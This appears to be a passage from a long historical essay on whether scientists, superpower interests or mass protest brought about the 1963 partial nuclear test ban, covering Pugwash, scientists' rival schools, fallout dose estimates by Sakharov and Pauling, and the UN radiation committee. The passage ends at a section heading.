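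Sponsors had their own reasons to exaggerate. Sachse recounts in *Patronage Impossible* that Cyrus Eaton, who had paid for the first conference, was still telling reporters in September 1960 about the next session of "his" Pugwash scientists' conference. In *The Pugwash scientists’ conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961*, Zaidi takes Eaton's commitment to peace more seriously than most historians have, but also describes a contest between Eaton and the scientists for influence over the meetings. Kraft and Sachse (2020) point out in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* that participants and biographers established the basic story of Pugwash and dwelt on its successes.

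### What newer histories add and correct

Evangelista says that recent work on the Soviet side, by Geoffrey Roberts, Fabian Lüscher, David Holloway and several Russian scholars, gives a much fuller account than he could. Roberts finds that Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and communist, played a key role in the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, working on it with the firmly anti-communist Russell. Communists therefore helped to found the movement, and the old picture of innocent Western scientists whose movement Moscow later infiltrated is too simple. Holloway looks more broadly at the place of physicists between the Soviet state and anything resembling a civil society.

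The main correction to this view is that the Soviet state directed its delegates closely. In *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain*, da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov describe how a few Soviet scientists timidly began attending foreign conferences in the mid-1950s, and how this soon became official strategy. Lüscher's *Party, Peers, Publicity* makes the same point about Pugwash by examining the Party's directives, but as its title suggests, the delegates had overlapping loyalties and did not serve the Party alone. Topchiev, for example, obeyed the Party but also brought home Szilard's idea for bilateral talks.

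Washington also exercised some control over these contacts. In the early 1960s the State Department forbade members of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's advisory board to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash, although these members' connections made them worth talking to.

Gordon Barrett, whose study Krige reviews in the forum by Evangelista and colleagues, found that the Chinese Communist Party chose its Pugwash delegates more for political reliability than for scientific knowledge, briefed them before meetings and debriefed them afterwards. He argues that they were there partly to obscure China's own nuclear ambitions. China tested a bomb in 1964 and its scientists stopped attending. So a centralised state could take part in these meetings for years with no sign that its leaders learned anything from them. Krige thinks Barrett is too hostile to China,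 but the case still suggests that contact and centralisation are not enough to give scientists influence when the leader has already made up his mind.

The same problem affects the Soviet evidence. Khrushchev, like Kennedy, chose whom to listen to, and the Party also decided which scientists could travel. He may have encouraged contacts because he already wanted a test ban. Cases where Soviet experts changed their minds are stronger evidence of influence. According to Evangelista, Soviet Pugwash members did not at first accept the American argument that missile defences were dangerous, and their American colleagues worked hard to persuade them. In 1972 the Soviet government signed a treaty based on that argument.

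Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) object to this whole literature, including *Unarmed Forces*. They complain that scholars have built dozens of complex models of how ideas influenced the Soviet Union but only a few sketchy accounts of its economic incentives. Risse-Kappen had already offered a partial answer. Gorbachev's two predecessors faced much the same economic decline and responded by building more missiles, so the decline alone cannot explain why he chose differently. This is a good argument about the form Soviet policy took, but a government that could no longer afford the arms race had its own reasons to want limits on it, even without contact between its scientists and Americans.

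## The view that governments or public protest decided

Brooks and Wohlforth were writing about the 1980s, but people had doubted the scientists' influence on the test ban since the negotiations of the early 1960s. The doubters make three arguments. The first is that scientists disagreed with each other and let their politics affect their advice. The second is that officials listened only to scientists who already accepted official assumptions. The third is that the superpowers' interests or mass protest produced the agreements instead.

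### Scientists who disagreed

The political scientist Robert Gilpin sorted American scientists into three schools in *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1962), the classic account of their quarrel. The control school believed that only international control of nuclear weapons could make anyone safe. The Federation of American Scientists' essay of the same title traces this school to the Franck Report, which scientists at the University of Chicago drafted under James Franck. The finite containment school accepted that the United States had to deter the Soviet Union, but thought agreements could slow the arms race and that a test ban was an obvious place to start. The infinite containment school thought the United States could not safely stop improving its weapons unless the Soviet Union changed.

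Bethe belonged to the finite containment school and Teller to the infinite one. Both knew weapons design at first hand, and they sometimes agreed about the physics. In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist who had written a book with Teller, calculated that a country could hide a test by decoupling, or exploding the device in a large underground cavity to weaken its seismic signal. Bethe accepted the calculation even though it made the ban he wanted harder to get, and he helped present it to Soviet scientists in Geneva. He later said he had felt "deeply embarrassed", because the theory implied that the Russians might cheat on a massive scale. Teller and Latter took a much darker view of the Russians in their book. The two sides could therefore agree on how the cavity would work and still disagree about whether the Soviet government would dig one, which physicists have no special skill in judging.

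Gilpin concluded that the American scientists at Geneva were as political as the Soviet ones and did not realise it. In *Mixing Science with Politics*, a reviewer in turn accused Gilpin of presenting politically controversial views as objective truth, and of leaving out a good defence of the scientists who favoured a ban.

### Political questions in technical form

Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, examined the same problem with more sympathy for the scientists. They interviewed Eisenhower, Bethe, Teller and most of the other Americans involved. A government considering a test ban, they wrote, has to answer some questions that are almost purely scientific, such as how much harm fallout does, and others where science helps only a little, such as what the Senate will accept. Judging whether a monitoring system is "adequate" involves both kinds of question.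 Where the science is uncertain, scientists can honestly give a wide range of answers, so personal politics can decide which one a president hears.

Teller and the chemist Linus Pauling, who campaigned against testing, openly mixed science and politics. Jacobson and Stein did not think this did great harm, because listeners could usually spot the politics. They worried more about advisers who mixed the two subtly, perhaps without noticing. Advisers often gave their answers as numbers, which made the answers look more certain than they were.

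One of Jacobson and Stein's examples shows how much a politician could miss. Scientists first put the seismic magnitude of the RAINIER test at 4.25 and later revised it to 4.1. As a rule of thumb, earthquakes become about ten times as common with each full step down the scale, so the correction meant that about 40 per cent more earthquakes were at least as strong as RAINIER. But measurements in this range had a margin of error of 0.4 either way, which could multiply or divide the estimated number of earthquakes by about two and a half. A president who heard only that the magnitude was 4.1 instead of 4.25 would not have known whether the monitoring problem had become much worse or hardly changed.

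Jacobson and Stein suspected that hopes for a more orderly world had made the scientists who advised Eisenhower in 1958 too optimistic about monitoring. The advisers also lacked the right expertise. The panel that Bethe chaired, whose report shaped the first American policy on a ban, had no seismologist, and the President's Science Advisory Committee did not have one until 1962.

The government was at least as much to blame as the scientists, because it used them to avoid settling its own disagreements. The Atomic Energy Commission and the science advisers were on opposite sides over a ban, and technical conferences suited both. Supporters saw the conferences as progress, while opponents saw them as a delay or a test of Soviet sincerity. As a result, scientists went to Geneva in 1958 with what Jacobson and Stein call "very skimpy instructions" and in effect decided how small an explosion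 the monitoring system had to detect, a question nobody at the top of the government had settled. Gilpin blamed the scientists for mistakes at Geneva, but Jacobson and Stein thought it fairer to ask first why the government had given them the job.

This weakens Haas's theory, which depends on agreement among experts, more than Evangelista's. But politically biased advice can still be effective. Jacobson and Stein thought that without the experts' report of 1958 the United States might never have entered negotiations. Bethe's concession on decoupling also counts against the most cynical version of the argument, since he gave up a technical point that helped his own side.

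### Influence on the government's terms

The historian Paul Rubinson argues that access to government had drawbacks for scientists. His dissertation, *Containing science*, describes how the American government dealt with scientists who opposed nuclear weapons. The government questioned the loyalty of some who made moral arguments. When others made technical arguments, it promoted scientists who had technical objections of their own to disarmament. Sometimes it adopted its critics' arguments as its own. Rubinson calls this "scientific containment" and concludes that it consistently defeated the scientists' dissent.

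Pauling, who organised a petition against testing, fared worst. After Eisenhower's re-election in 1956, according to EBSCO, the secretary of health, education and welfare cut off funding for one of Pauling's research projects. His opponents called him disloyal. In 2011 Rubinson contrasted him with the government's advisers and the American members of Pugwash, who could keep their standing only if they upheld nuclear deterrence. On this account, Bethe and Wiesner could argue about how to detect a test, but would have lost their influence if they had questioned whether the United States should have the bomb.

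Rubinson's later book, *Redefining Science* (2016), describes how this affected scientists as a group. The government treated science as strictly technical work in the service of national security, and many activist scientists responded by making only technical arguments. When mass protest returned in the 1980s, protesters called nuclear weapons immoral, an argument most scientists had given up.

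Pauling's treatment is good evidence that scientists suffered for moral opposition, but it does not show that the advisers were hiding their real views. Adler's theorists had come to believe in deterrence on their own, and the government may have chosen people like them without pressing anyone. Whether the scientists were consistently defeated also depends on what they wanted. They failed to achieve disarmament, but a test ban was a smaller aim that an official who believed in deterrence could accept, particularly if underground testing continued. Rubinson's argument therefore explains fairly well why scientists might have helped to obtain the 1963 treaty and nothing more ambitious.

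Outsiders will find it hard to establish what the Pugwash members really thought. Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) lists the conferences' privacy and the organisation's complicated structure among the obstacles to research. These obstacles make it as hard to prove that the members had no influence as to prove that they had a great deal.

### Who advised Eisenhower

Benjamin Greene's *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963* (2006) shows how much depended on which experts reached the president. Greene argues that Eisenhower strongly wanted a test ban, which he hoped would ease tensions and slow the arms race. But as Snead (2008) summarises Greene's case in a review, Strauss controlled what Eisenhower heard until 1957 and kept almost all dissenting opinion from him. The new science advisory committee then contradicted Strauss's experts, and Eisenhower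 never settled on a coherent negotiating strategy.

In his 1961 farewell address, Eisenhower warned that public policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite". Greene (2015), in *Captive of a Scientific‐Technological Elite*, applies the phrase to the people inside the administration who monopolised technical conclusions and held the president back. This is awkward evidence for the sceptics, because if Strauss and his allies could frustrate a president for years by deciding which scientists he heard, technical advice mattered a great deal, although it worked against a ban in those years.

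Jacobson and Stein, by contrast, found that Eisenhower saw little advantage to American security in a test ban and doubted that the Soviet Union would accept reasonable terms. He remained sceptical of the 1963 treaty even after Kennedy's negotiators had agreed to it. A reviewer of Greene in *Technology and Culture* predicted that his conclusions would be controversial, partly because they imply that Eisenhower had weak control over his own administration.

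Greene worked in government archives, so he has better sources for what Eisenhower said at the time than Jacobson and Stein, who had to rely on memoirs, interviews and the records of the negotiations. The timing also supports Greene's account, since Eisenhower got new advisers in November 1957 and offered to suspend testing the following August. But in the meantime the Soviet government had announced its own suspension and protest was growing, so the new advice was not the only thing that had changed.

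### The interests of the superpowers

A stricter version of the sceptical case holds that it hardly matters whom Eisenhower listened to, because the two governments would agree only when agreement suited them. Jacobson and Stein compare 1958 with 1963. In 1958 the United States seemed to be ahead in every kind of nuclear weapon. By 1963 the Soviet Union had exploded bigger bombs than the United States ever had, while the Americans still led in weapons below one megaton. Both countries seemed to be near the theoretical limits of weapons design and to have learned most of what interested them. Each was also more confident that its forces could do what it needed.

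Meanwhile, the Soviet and American governments had both begun to worry more about other countries. The Soviet government feared a West German bomb, and both wanted to hold back China. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave them another reason to reduce the danger. China and France would not join the treaty, so signing it meant that each government had to defy a major ally, which governments do not usually do to please their scientific advisers.

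The history of the partial ban also supports this argument. In November 1958 Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee proposed seeking a partial ban instead of a complete one. He said the United States could police a ban on atmospheric tests with its own instruments. The United States did not seriously propose such a treaty until August 1962, and it signed one a year later. By then the idea had been available for almost five years, and a politician had brought it to public notice. If ideas and access were enough, the treaty should have come much sooner.

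Still, a government that wants to hold back China has to decide which tests to ban and how to check for violations. What the United States thought it could safely accept depended on its instruments. By 1963, according to Jacobson and Stein, it thought it could detect Soviet underground explosions from outside the Soviet Union as well as it had expected in 1958 to detect them with stations inside. The two sides still left underground tests out of the treaty, an omission that Barth, writing in *Physics Today*, traces to their failure in 1959 to agree on how to detect small ones. Jacobson and Stein also think there might have been no treaty without Kennedy's leadership, which suggests that interests alone did not settle the matter.

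### Mass protest

Historians of the peace movement reply that governments had help in discovering these interests. Robert Divine, in his 1978 history of the debate under Eisenhower, stressed how public fear of fallout pushed a reluctant administration towards stopping its tests. Lawrence Wittner makes a much broader claim about protest around the world. His *Resisting the Bomb* uses the files of peace groups and formerly top-secret government records to describe officials who first tried to repress the movement, then tried to contain it, and finally accommodated it. At the Wilson Center, he credited public pressure with both the moratorium of 1958 and Kennedy's signature on the test ban treaty in 1963. *The Power of Protest*, an essay, compares leaving the movement out of the history of nuclear restraint to writing about civil rights laws without mentioning the civil rights movement.

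The movement was large. The British marches between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston drew as many as 150,000 people, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*. In the United States, forty-eight prominent people signed a newspaper advertisement for the group SANE that called on all countries to stop testing immediately. The Arms Control Association's *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963* calls the public concern that such groups stirred up "a key factor" behind the 1958 moratorium. As recently as 2023, Wittner made a less cautious claim, writing in *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* that the disarmament campaign "produced the treaty".

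The case that protest decided the outcome is strongest for 1958. Waging Nonviolence's *mass mobilization stopped nuclear war* (2017), an interview, argues that the Eisenhower administration had never planned to stop testing, but did so without a treaty once protest had "boxed in" the president. Jacobson and Stein partly confirm this. The administration proposed the experts' conference partly to defuse public pressure so that it could carry out its tests that summer, and once the moratorium began, the government found it very hard to end. Officials evidently cared what the public thought, but their first response was to offer talks and carry on testing.

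Jacobson and Stein also found that the negotiations aroused little public interest, apart from a few moments such as the Soviet return to testing in 1961 and the signing of the treaty. Protest might therefore explain why governments began to talk, but not why they reached agreement five years later. The explanation is even weaker for the Soviet side, since Khrushchev had no voters to fear and ended the moratorium abruptly when he wanted to test. Peace Magazine mentions dissent in Communist countries, but its example is Sakharov, a physicist and weapons designer.

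The terms of the 1963 treaty do little to help choose between the accounts, because every account can explain them. They fit Wittner's, since they are roughly what a public frightened of fallout would have settled for. The movement then shrank, partly because many people thought the danger had passed, according to Peace Magazine. But the terms also suited weapons laboratories that wanted to go on testing underground, and governments that could not agree about inspection. In the period after the signing, the United States tested underground almost ten times as often as the Soviet Union.

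### Where the accounts disagree

Few of these writers deny that scientists were present or that governments had interests. They disagree on four questions, which the episodes from the 1950s to the 1990s can help answer.

1. Who created the demand for a limit on testing? Wittner credits the protesters. But if scientists' measurements of fallout came before the alarm and changed what people asked for, protest and expertise are parts of the same explanation.
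2. Did the experts agree, and about what? *The emergence of cooperation* gives a community of experts a key part in creating arms control, whereas Gilpin finds rival schools. It matters whether they disagreed about measurements, which further experiments could settle, or about Soviet intentions, which experiments could not.
3. Did their proposals move leaders? Evangelista thinks they did, at least at times. Rubinson would expect leaders to take up only what already suited them. The cases to look for are reversals that followed a scientists' proposal.
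4. Would the treaty have come without them? If interests or protest were enough, a similar agreement should have followed at about the same time whatever the scientists did. If the scientists mattered, their absence should have changed its date, its terms or whether anyone signed it.

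## Did fallout research create the demand for a test ban?

Some of the public alarm about fallout came before scientists' measurements. Political leaders began calling for a halt to testing within weeks of the Bravo accident in 1954, before scientists outside government had published much about it. Research mattered more in the following years, when it persuaded people living far from test sites that they were at risk too.

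### How fallout reaches people

Strontium-90 comes down with the rain onto pasture. Cows eat the grass and children drink the milk. The body builds some of the strontium into growing bone along with calcium, and there it irradiates the marrow for years. Milk was the best-known route, but grain was a worse one, because a cow filters out much of the strontium it eats, whereas people who live on rice or wheat take it straight from the plant. Scientists working for the United Nations estimated in 1958 that rice eaters might receive five times the marrow dose of milk drinkers. Most of the strontium fell between 10 and 50 degrees north, where much of the world's population lived.

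Iodine-131 also reaches people through milk, but it collects in the thyroid gland. Its half-life is only about eight days, so it is dangerous mainly in the weeks after a test. Small children are most at risk, because they drink a lot of milk and have small thyroids.

A nuclear explosion releases neutrons that turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. Plants absorb it as carbon dioxide, and it then enters all food and every tissue of the body. It has a half-life of about 5,700 years, so people will be absorbing carbon-14 from the tests of the 1950s for hundreds of generations. It attracted less notice than strontium-90 because cosmic rays also make carbon-14, and the tests raised the natural level by only about 2 per cent. Strontium-90 has no natural background, as von Hippel (2022) points out in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, so any found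 in a child's tooth had come from a bomb.

Officials could mislead the public without saying anything false, because measures that reduce local fallout can increase global fallout. Foreign Secretary Selwyn Lloyd told the House of Commons that Britain's 1957 tests would be high air bursts and would not involve heavy fallout. The editors of the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter replied that he presumably meant local fallout, since exploding a bomb high up spreads more of its debris around the world.

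### The argument over small doses

Nobody doubted that large doses of radiation kill, but scientists disagreed about the effects of doses no larger than those people receive from nature. Percy Spender, the Australian delegate, told the UN General Assembly's First Committee that over thirty years a person at sea level typically absorbs about 1.5 roentgens (an older unit of radiation) from cosmic rays, up to 3 from soil and rocks, and about 1 from potassium (*First Committee, 777th Meeting*, 1955).

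One view was that harm is proportional to dose, so even the smallest dose does some damage. The argument for this was strongest for inherited disease, because a single ionisation can alter a gene. Even very weak radiation will therefore alter some genes if enough people receive it. The other view was that the body repairs slight damage, so radiation below some threshold does no harm.

Scientists could not measure the harm from fallout by counting cases, because any extra cancers or birth defects would be undetectable among the far larger number that occur anyway. They had to extrapolate from animals and from people who had received much larger doses. In December 1958 the Swedish physicist Rolf Sievert told the UN that recent experiments had cast doubt on whether harm is strictly proportional to dose when small doses are spread over long periods. The US National Academies still assumed proportionality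 in their 2006 review of the subject.

If risk is proportional to radiation dose, multiplying a tiny personal risk by the number of people exposed gives a death toll. The calculation below covers the fission products of all atmospheric tests, which include strontium-90 and iodine-131 but not carbon-14. It uses modern figures that von Hippel takes from the UN and the National Academies.

1. The world's population received about 4 million person-sieverts, which is everybody's dose added together. Divided among the 3.2 billion people alive in 1963, that is 0.00125 sieverts each, or roughly what nature supplies in a year.
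2. At the low end of the Academies' range, one sievert brings a 5 per cent risk of cancer. The risk per person is 0.00125 × 0.05, or one in 16,000.
3. About half of these cancers are fatal, so the risk of dying is one in 32,000.
4. One in 32,000 of 3.2 billion people is 100,000 deaths.

Teller preferred figures like the one in the third step. According to Richards and Zavales, he concluded that cigarettes would shorten lives far more than fallout. Pauling preferred figures like the one in the fourth step. Both could be right about the same bomb, since Teller was telling an individual how much to worry and Pauling was telling governments how many people they would kill. They also disagreed about the science, because Teller doubted that such small doses did any harm. But a physicist who accepted every step of the calculation would still have to decide whether better weapons justified 100,000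 deaths, scattered across countries that had no say in the tests.

### Sakharov's estimate

Sakharov, then one of the leading designers of Soviet hydrogen bombs, came to the subject through a propaganda assignment. Teller had turned Eisenhower against a test ban by promising that further tests would lead to nearly "clean" weapons, which would get almost all their energy from fusion and leave little fallout. According to *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, a history from the American Institute of Physics, the head of the Soviet bomb programme, Igor Kurchatov, asked Sakharov in 1957 for an article denouncing clean bombs. Another Soviet physicist, O. I. Leipunskii, had realised that such a bomb would still make carbon-14, because fusion releases neutrons too.

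Sakharov (1958), in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, estimated the harm from each megaton of explosive yield. He began with the dose a person would receive by living through the carbon's entire decay, 0.00075 roentgens per megaton. Many generations share that dose, so he multiplied it by 30 billion, the average population he expected over the next few thousand years. He assumed that one roentgen gives one person in 10,000 a hereditary disease, which makes about 2,200 cases per megaton. He thought cancer and other effects at least tripled the number, to 6,600 victims over some 8,000 years.

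Strontium and caesium raised the total to about 10,000 victims per megaton. Sakharov put the tests up to that time at 50 megatons, which meant half a million victims. He called this estimate conservative, and his figure for the yield was certainly low, because the true yield by the end of 1957 was about 95 megatons.

A few months later Pauling published his own estimate for carbon-14 in *Science*. He expected 30 megatons of tests to cause gross physical or mental defects in 55,000 children, or about 1,800 per megaton, which is close to Sakharov's 2,200 hereditary cases. He also expected many more stillbirths and deaths of embryos and newborns. The agreement is impressive because Sakharov was then unknown outside the Soviet weapons programme, but it doesn't confirm the assumption both men made, that harm is proportional to dose. If that assumption was wrong, so were both estimates.

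Sakharov also answered people who called tests harmless. Some pointed out that cosmic rays deliver a larger dose. He replied that two world wars had added less than 10 per cent to the century's death rate, but this did not make war normal. Others compared fallout with car accidents. Sakharov thought the comparison failed because cars improve people's lives and a careless driver can be held responsible, whereas nobody can prove that radiation caused a particular death. He was especially troubled that future generations could not defend themselves. In his memoirs, excerpted in sakharov.space's *Responsibility of the Scientist*, he called work on the article "an important stage" in forming his moral views on testing.

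The article changed Sakharov more than it changed policy. Almost nobody in the West noticed it, even though the American government was having the journal translated. It appeared in the Soviet Union in June 1958, when the government had already announced that it was stopping tests and had good reason to welcome an attack on American ones. The real trial of his influence came in 1961, when he told Khrushchev that many of the planned large tests were unnecessary. Khrushchev replied that if he listened to such people he would be "a jellyfish and not Chairman of the Council of Ministers". In 1961 and 1962 the Soviet Union and the United States exploded 264 megatons between them, more than five times the total Sakharov had used in his article.

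Sakharov's figures have held up fairly well. Von Hippel starts from the UN's estimate that carbon-14 from all atmospheric tests will eventually deliver 26 million person-sieverts, about 90 per cent of it after 2050. Using the National Academies' figures for cancer risk, that dose would cause between 1.3 and 5.2 million serious health effects over thousands of years. Sakharov's method, applied to the final total of 440 megatons, gives about 3 million. He assumed too large a future population and too low a risk of cancer, and the two errors roughly cancel out. On the same assumptions, the fission products add another 200,000 to 800,000 cancers.

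The modern estimate still depends on the assumption that harm is proportional to radiation dose and on a guess that the world population will stay at 10 billion. It is also somewhat too high, because burning coal and oil has since diluted the carbon-14 with ordinary carbon. It will never be possible to identify the victims statistically.

### From the *Lucky Dragon* to Pauling's petition

The Atomic Energy Commission was studying worldwide fallout before the public had heard of it. From 1953 its Project Sunshine analysed soil, plants and food from many countries for strontium-90. The work was secret at first and produced no demand for a test ban. On 1 March 1954, local time, the Bravo test contaminated the fishing boat *Lucky Dragon* and gave its crew radiation sickness. At the beginning of April, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill" on testing. The crew's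 illness gave him enough reason to do so without a theory about the effects of small doses.

But the crew had suffered from local fallout, which a government can deal with by clearing a larger area of ocean. Research was needed to show that the tests also affected people in Delhi or St. Louis. Rotblat began studying the fallout in 1954. From a Japanese scientist's measurements of the ash on the boat, he inferred that much of the bomb's energy had come from splitting uranium, which meant far more radioactive debris than a mainly fusion bomb would leave. His calculations showed that the United States had greatly understated the radioactivity its tests released, and wide press coverage of them added to public anger (Gronlund 2023, *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*). Scientists outside government in two countries had thus corrected an official account that most citizens could not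 check.

The Commission responded in February 1955 with its own report on fallout, which critics called a biased defence of testing. In January 1956 one of its members, the chemist Willard Libby, drew on Project Sunshine in a lecture, *The Radioactive Fallout and Radioactive Strontium* (1956), to argue that the long-term effects of fallout from large weapons were "not as great as are generally supposed". Expertise in the chemistry did not commit a scientist to either side on testing. Libby had invented radiocarbon dating, and Sakharov later cited his book on the subject.

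Pauling launched his petition in the spring of 1957. It asked for an international agreement to stop testing nuclear bombs because every added amount of radiation damages human health, a claim it stated as fact although it was one side of the threshold dispute. About 2,000 American scientists signed within two weeks. Pauling took the petition to the UN in January 1958, and it eventually had about 11,000 signatures from around the world. Most of the signatories were almost certainly not specialists in the effects of radiation, so the number of signatures is better evidence of how scientists felt than of what radiation does. According to von Hippel, a Senate subcommittee summoned Pauling in 1960 and asked whether communists had helped him.

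By then Congress had also taken up the subject. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1957) wrote to Strauss on 3 May to confirm eight days of open hearings on fallout and its effects on man. Gallup polls that year found that about half of Americans considered fallout a real danger, and a little over 60 per cent were willing to stop testing hydrogen bombs if every other country did. The polls do not show how much of this came from Bravo, Pauling or the hearings. But officials noticed the public's concern. In May 1958 Strauss gave the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, a report on testing. In it, the Commission's own advisers warned that continued testing was approaching a crisis because of widespread uneasiness, which they thought was often exaggerated.

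The St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, the best remembered of the fallout studies, came too late to create the demand for a test ban. It ran from 1959 to 1970, starting after the three powers had stopped testing. A baby tooth absorbs strontium while it forms, mostly before birth and in the first year of life, and keeps it. The child sheds the tooth about six or seven years later, so a tooth that arrived in 1960 showed how much strontium had been in the mother's and baby's food around 1953. Volunteers could therefore reconstruct past exposure without taking bone from anybody, but they had to wait years to see the effect of any given test. The first results appeared in 1961, in time to add to the pressure on Kennedy but not on Eisenhower.

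### The United Nations' scientific committee

Governments set up a scientific body of their own in the middle of this dispute. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *UNSCEAR* traces its origin to worried scientists who advised their governments about fallout, which is partly right. On 6 March 1955 the Federation of American Scientists (1955) made public a proposal for a UN commission to assess the dangers of bomb tests, agree on a danger threshold and report its findings. In June the American ambassador to the UN, Henry Cabot Lodge, announced that the United States would propose something similar, but the Federation's newsletter shows that his version was much more limited. The UN would "receive and assemble" information that states had collected on radiation of every kind. Fallout would now appear beside medical X-rays and natural radioactivity, and would look small in comparison.

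American politicians were open about their motives. Senator John Sparkman of Alabama wanted Eisenhower to take the lead in setting up an international study before he met the Soviet leaders that July. The study would give the president a powerful psychological weapon against expected Soviet moves, the New Zealand newspaper the *Press* reported in *Atom Fallout Dangers* (1955). Britain was preparing to test its own hydrogen bombs and had the same interest in treating fallout as a matter for specialists. Its delegate was the first to call the proposed body a "scientific committee". The Polish delegate complained that the Americans were trying to reassure public opinion, but he supported the proposal.

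The General Assembly created the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) on 3 December 1955. Fifteen governments each appointed a scientist, with alternates and advisers. The members were the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Czechoslovakia, Egypt, France, India, Japan, Mexico and Sweden. Only the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia came from the Soviet bloc. India wanted a wider membership. It also objected in the Assembly to a rule that only members of the UN and its agencies could supply data, which excluded communist China. The Indian delegate said politics was as out of place here as in meteorology or epidemic control. Three years later India was still complaining that the committee lacked information from a large part of the world.

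Those scientists first met in March 1956 and finished their first report in June 1958. They reached agreement largely by limiting what they had to agree on. They worked from data that governments sent in, gave wide ranges where the evidence was uncertain, and called any estimate of the effects tentative. On the most unfavourable assumptions, a draft estimated that continued testing could cause 2,000 to 30,000 cases of leukaemia a year, 6,000 to 170,000 bone tumours and 1,000 to 120,000 major genetic defects. Someone who thought fallout trivial and someone who thought it catastrophic could both sign a report with ranges this wide.

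The radiation committee could not use a range to settle whether tests should stop. The Soviet side wanted the report to call outright for an end to tests. The majority preferred a text that began as a Belgian compromise and became paragraph 54 of the final chapter. That paragraph concluded that all steps to reduce people's exposure to radiation would benefit human health, including avoiding unnecessary medical and industrial exposure and ending the contamination of the environment by nuclear explosions. The committee printed the Soviet wording in a footnote. Sievert, who represented Sweden, told the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1011th Meeting* (1958) that the quarrel had been about the radiation committee's terms of reference and that its members were unanimous on the science.

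In that debate each superpower used the parts of the report that suited it. The American delegate recommended it as a guide for doctors, engineers and the agencies that regulate radiation. His Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, said that continued testing could cause 3.75 million cases of leukaemia, bone cancer and serious genetic damage within a generation. If a generation is thirty years, that is 125,000 a year, which is within the range in the committee's draft.

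UNSCEAR's second report, in 1962, was less guarded. After the huge tests of the previous year, its members concluded that nothing could effectively prevent the harm from worldwide contamination, and that permanently ending nuclear tests would benefit present and future generations. By then the Soviet Union had caused most of the recent contamination, so the conclusion no longer suited only one side. UNSCEAR issued further reports in 1964, 1966 and 1969.

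### Did the committee calm the public?

Historians have been suspicious of these scientific reviews. Herran (2013), in *From unscare to UNSCEAR*, argues that an interest in playing down fallout shaped the committee from the start, and places it in the history of monitoring networks that the superpowers first built for military surveillance. The surveillance was valuable because debris from a foreign test reveals something about the bomb. By 1958 the United States had helped set up ninety-four monitoring facilities in fourteen countries to support the committee's work. Hamblin, in *A Dispassionate and Objective Effort*, shows that scientists at the American National Academy of Sciences carefully negotiated their 1956 radiation study, which had a reputation for independence, with the Atomic Energy Commission and Britain's Medical Research Council. The American delegation later remarked with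 satisfaction that UNSCEAR's dose estimates were very close to the Academy's.

This account is convincing about why Washington wanted the committee, but less convincing about what the committee did. The best evidence on this is two telegrams that Lodge sent from New York in May 1958. In the first, the State Department's *Telegram 1259 From USUN*, he wrote that America's habit of belittling fallout was losing it the respect of informed people and letting the Soviets cast the country as "the apologist for fallout". He wanted the government to publish its data and fully support the committee's findings, which he thought would dispel honest fear and "defeat alarmists". This is what the historians suspect. Lodge also noticed that carbon-14 gave Moscow an argument against the clean bomb.

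Less than two weeks later, after looking more closely at what the committee was going to publish, he explained in the State Department's *Telegram 1310 From USUN* that he now expected the report to strengthen the opposition to testing. Few of the facts were new, and many came from the American Academy's study. But the UN's scientists had left out the Academy's qualifications about Western security, and the UN's name would bring the findings worldwide attention. He thought it would not help much to point out that fallout was only a fraction of the hazard from medical and natural sources, because people would object to any danger from tests, however small. He advised the government to announce any move towards suspending tests before the report came out.

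The Americans had helped to create the committee to reassure people, but they could not control what it told them, partly because Soviet scientists took part. A purely Western committee could have issued a more soothing report, but Moscow would have dismissed it. Once Soviet scientists had accepted the figures, neither government could easily call them enemy propaganda, and in the UN General Assembly that autumn delegates cited the committee's conclusion as one reason why ending tests was urgent. Still, the committee's influence was modest. On 22 August 1958, about two months after it finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend tests, but the experts' conference in Geneva had ended the day before and is at least as likely a cause. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 despite three years of agreed data.

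### Fallout and underground tests

When Pauling wrote his petition, stopping tests and stopping fallout were practically the same demand, because nobody had yet contained a nuclear explosion underground. The RAINIER test did so four months later, and the two demands were no longer the same. Gerald Johnson, who ran the test programme at Livermore, recalled that worries about fallout stimulated the development of underground testing. In 1956 his team had waited up to three weeks for a wind that would keep local fallout acceptable. The campaign against fallout therefore helped to produce the technique that allowed testing to continue without fallout.

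Supporters of testing saw this quickly. Teller and his colleague Ernest Lawrence promoted a hydrogen bomb that was "95% clean", although only a very large bomb exploded very high up could come near that figure. In May 1958 Strauss suggested to Dulles that the United States might announce that it would hold only fallout-free tests in future, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss* (1958). Strauss was the strongest advocate of testing in the government, and he was prepared to give up fallout to keep the tests. Paragraph 54 would have allowed this, because it objected to contaminating the environment and did not mention testing as such. Lodge had made the same point in his second telegram, noting that the United States could say it was developing bombs that would not contaminate anything.

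Fallout research therefore explains much of the pressure against atmospheric tests, particularly why it spread to countries that no test had directly harmed. But it gives no reason to ban tests that release no radioactive material. People who wanted to stop those as well had to argue that testing drove the arms race, and then show that a government could detect secret tests, which strontium and carbon-14 could not help with. Pauling understood this. On 2 December 1961, during a visit to Moscow, Pauling (1961) wrote to Khrushchev suggesting that the Soviet Union invite American and British seismologists to work in its stations, on whatever conditions it chose, and study with their Soviet colleagues how to detect underground explosions.

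## Did the 1958 Geneva experts' conference make a ban negotiable?

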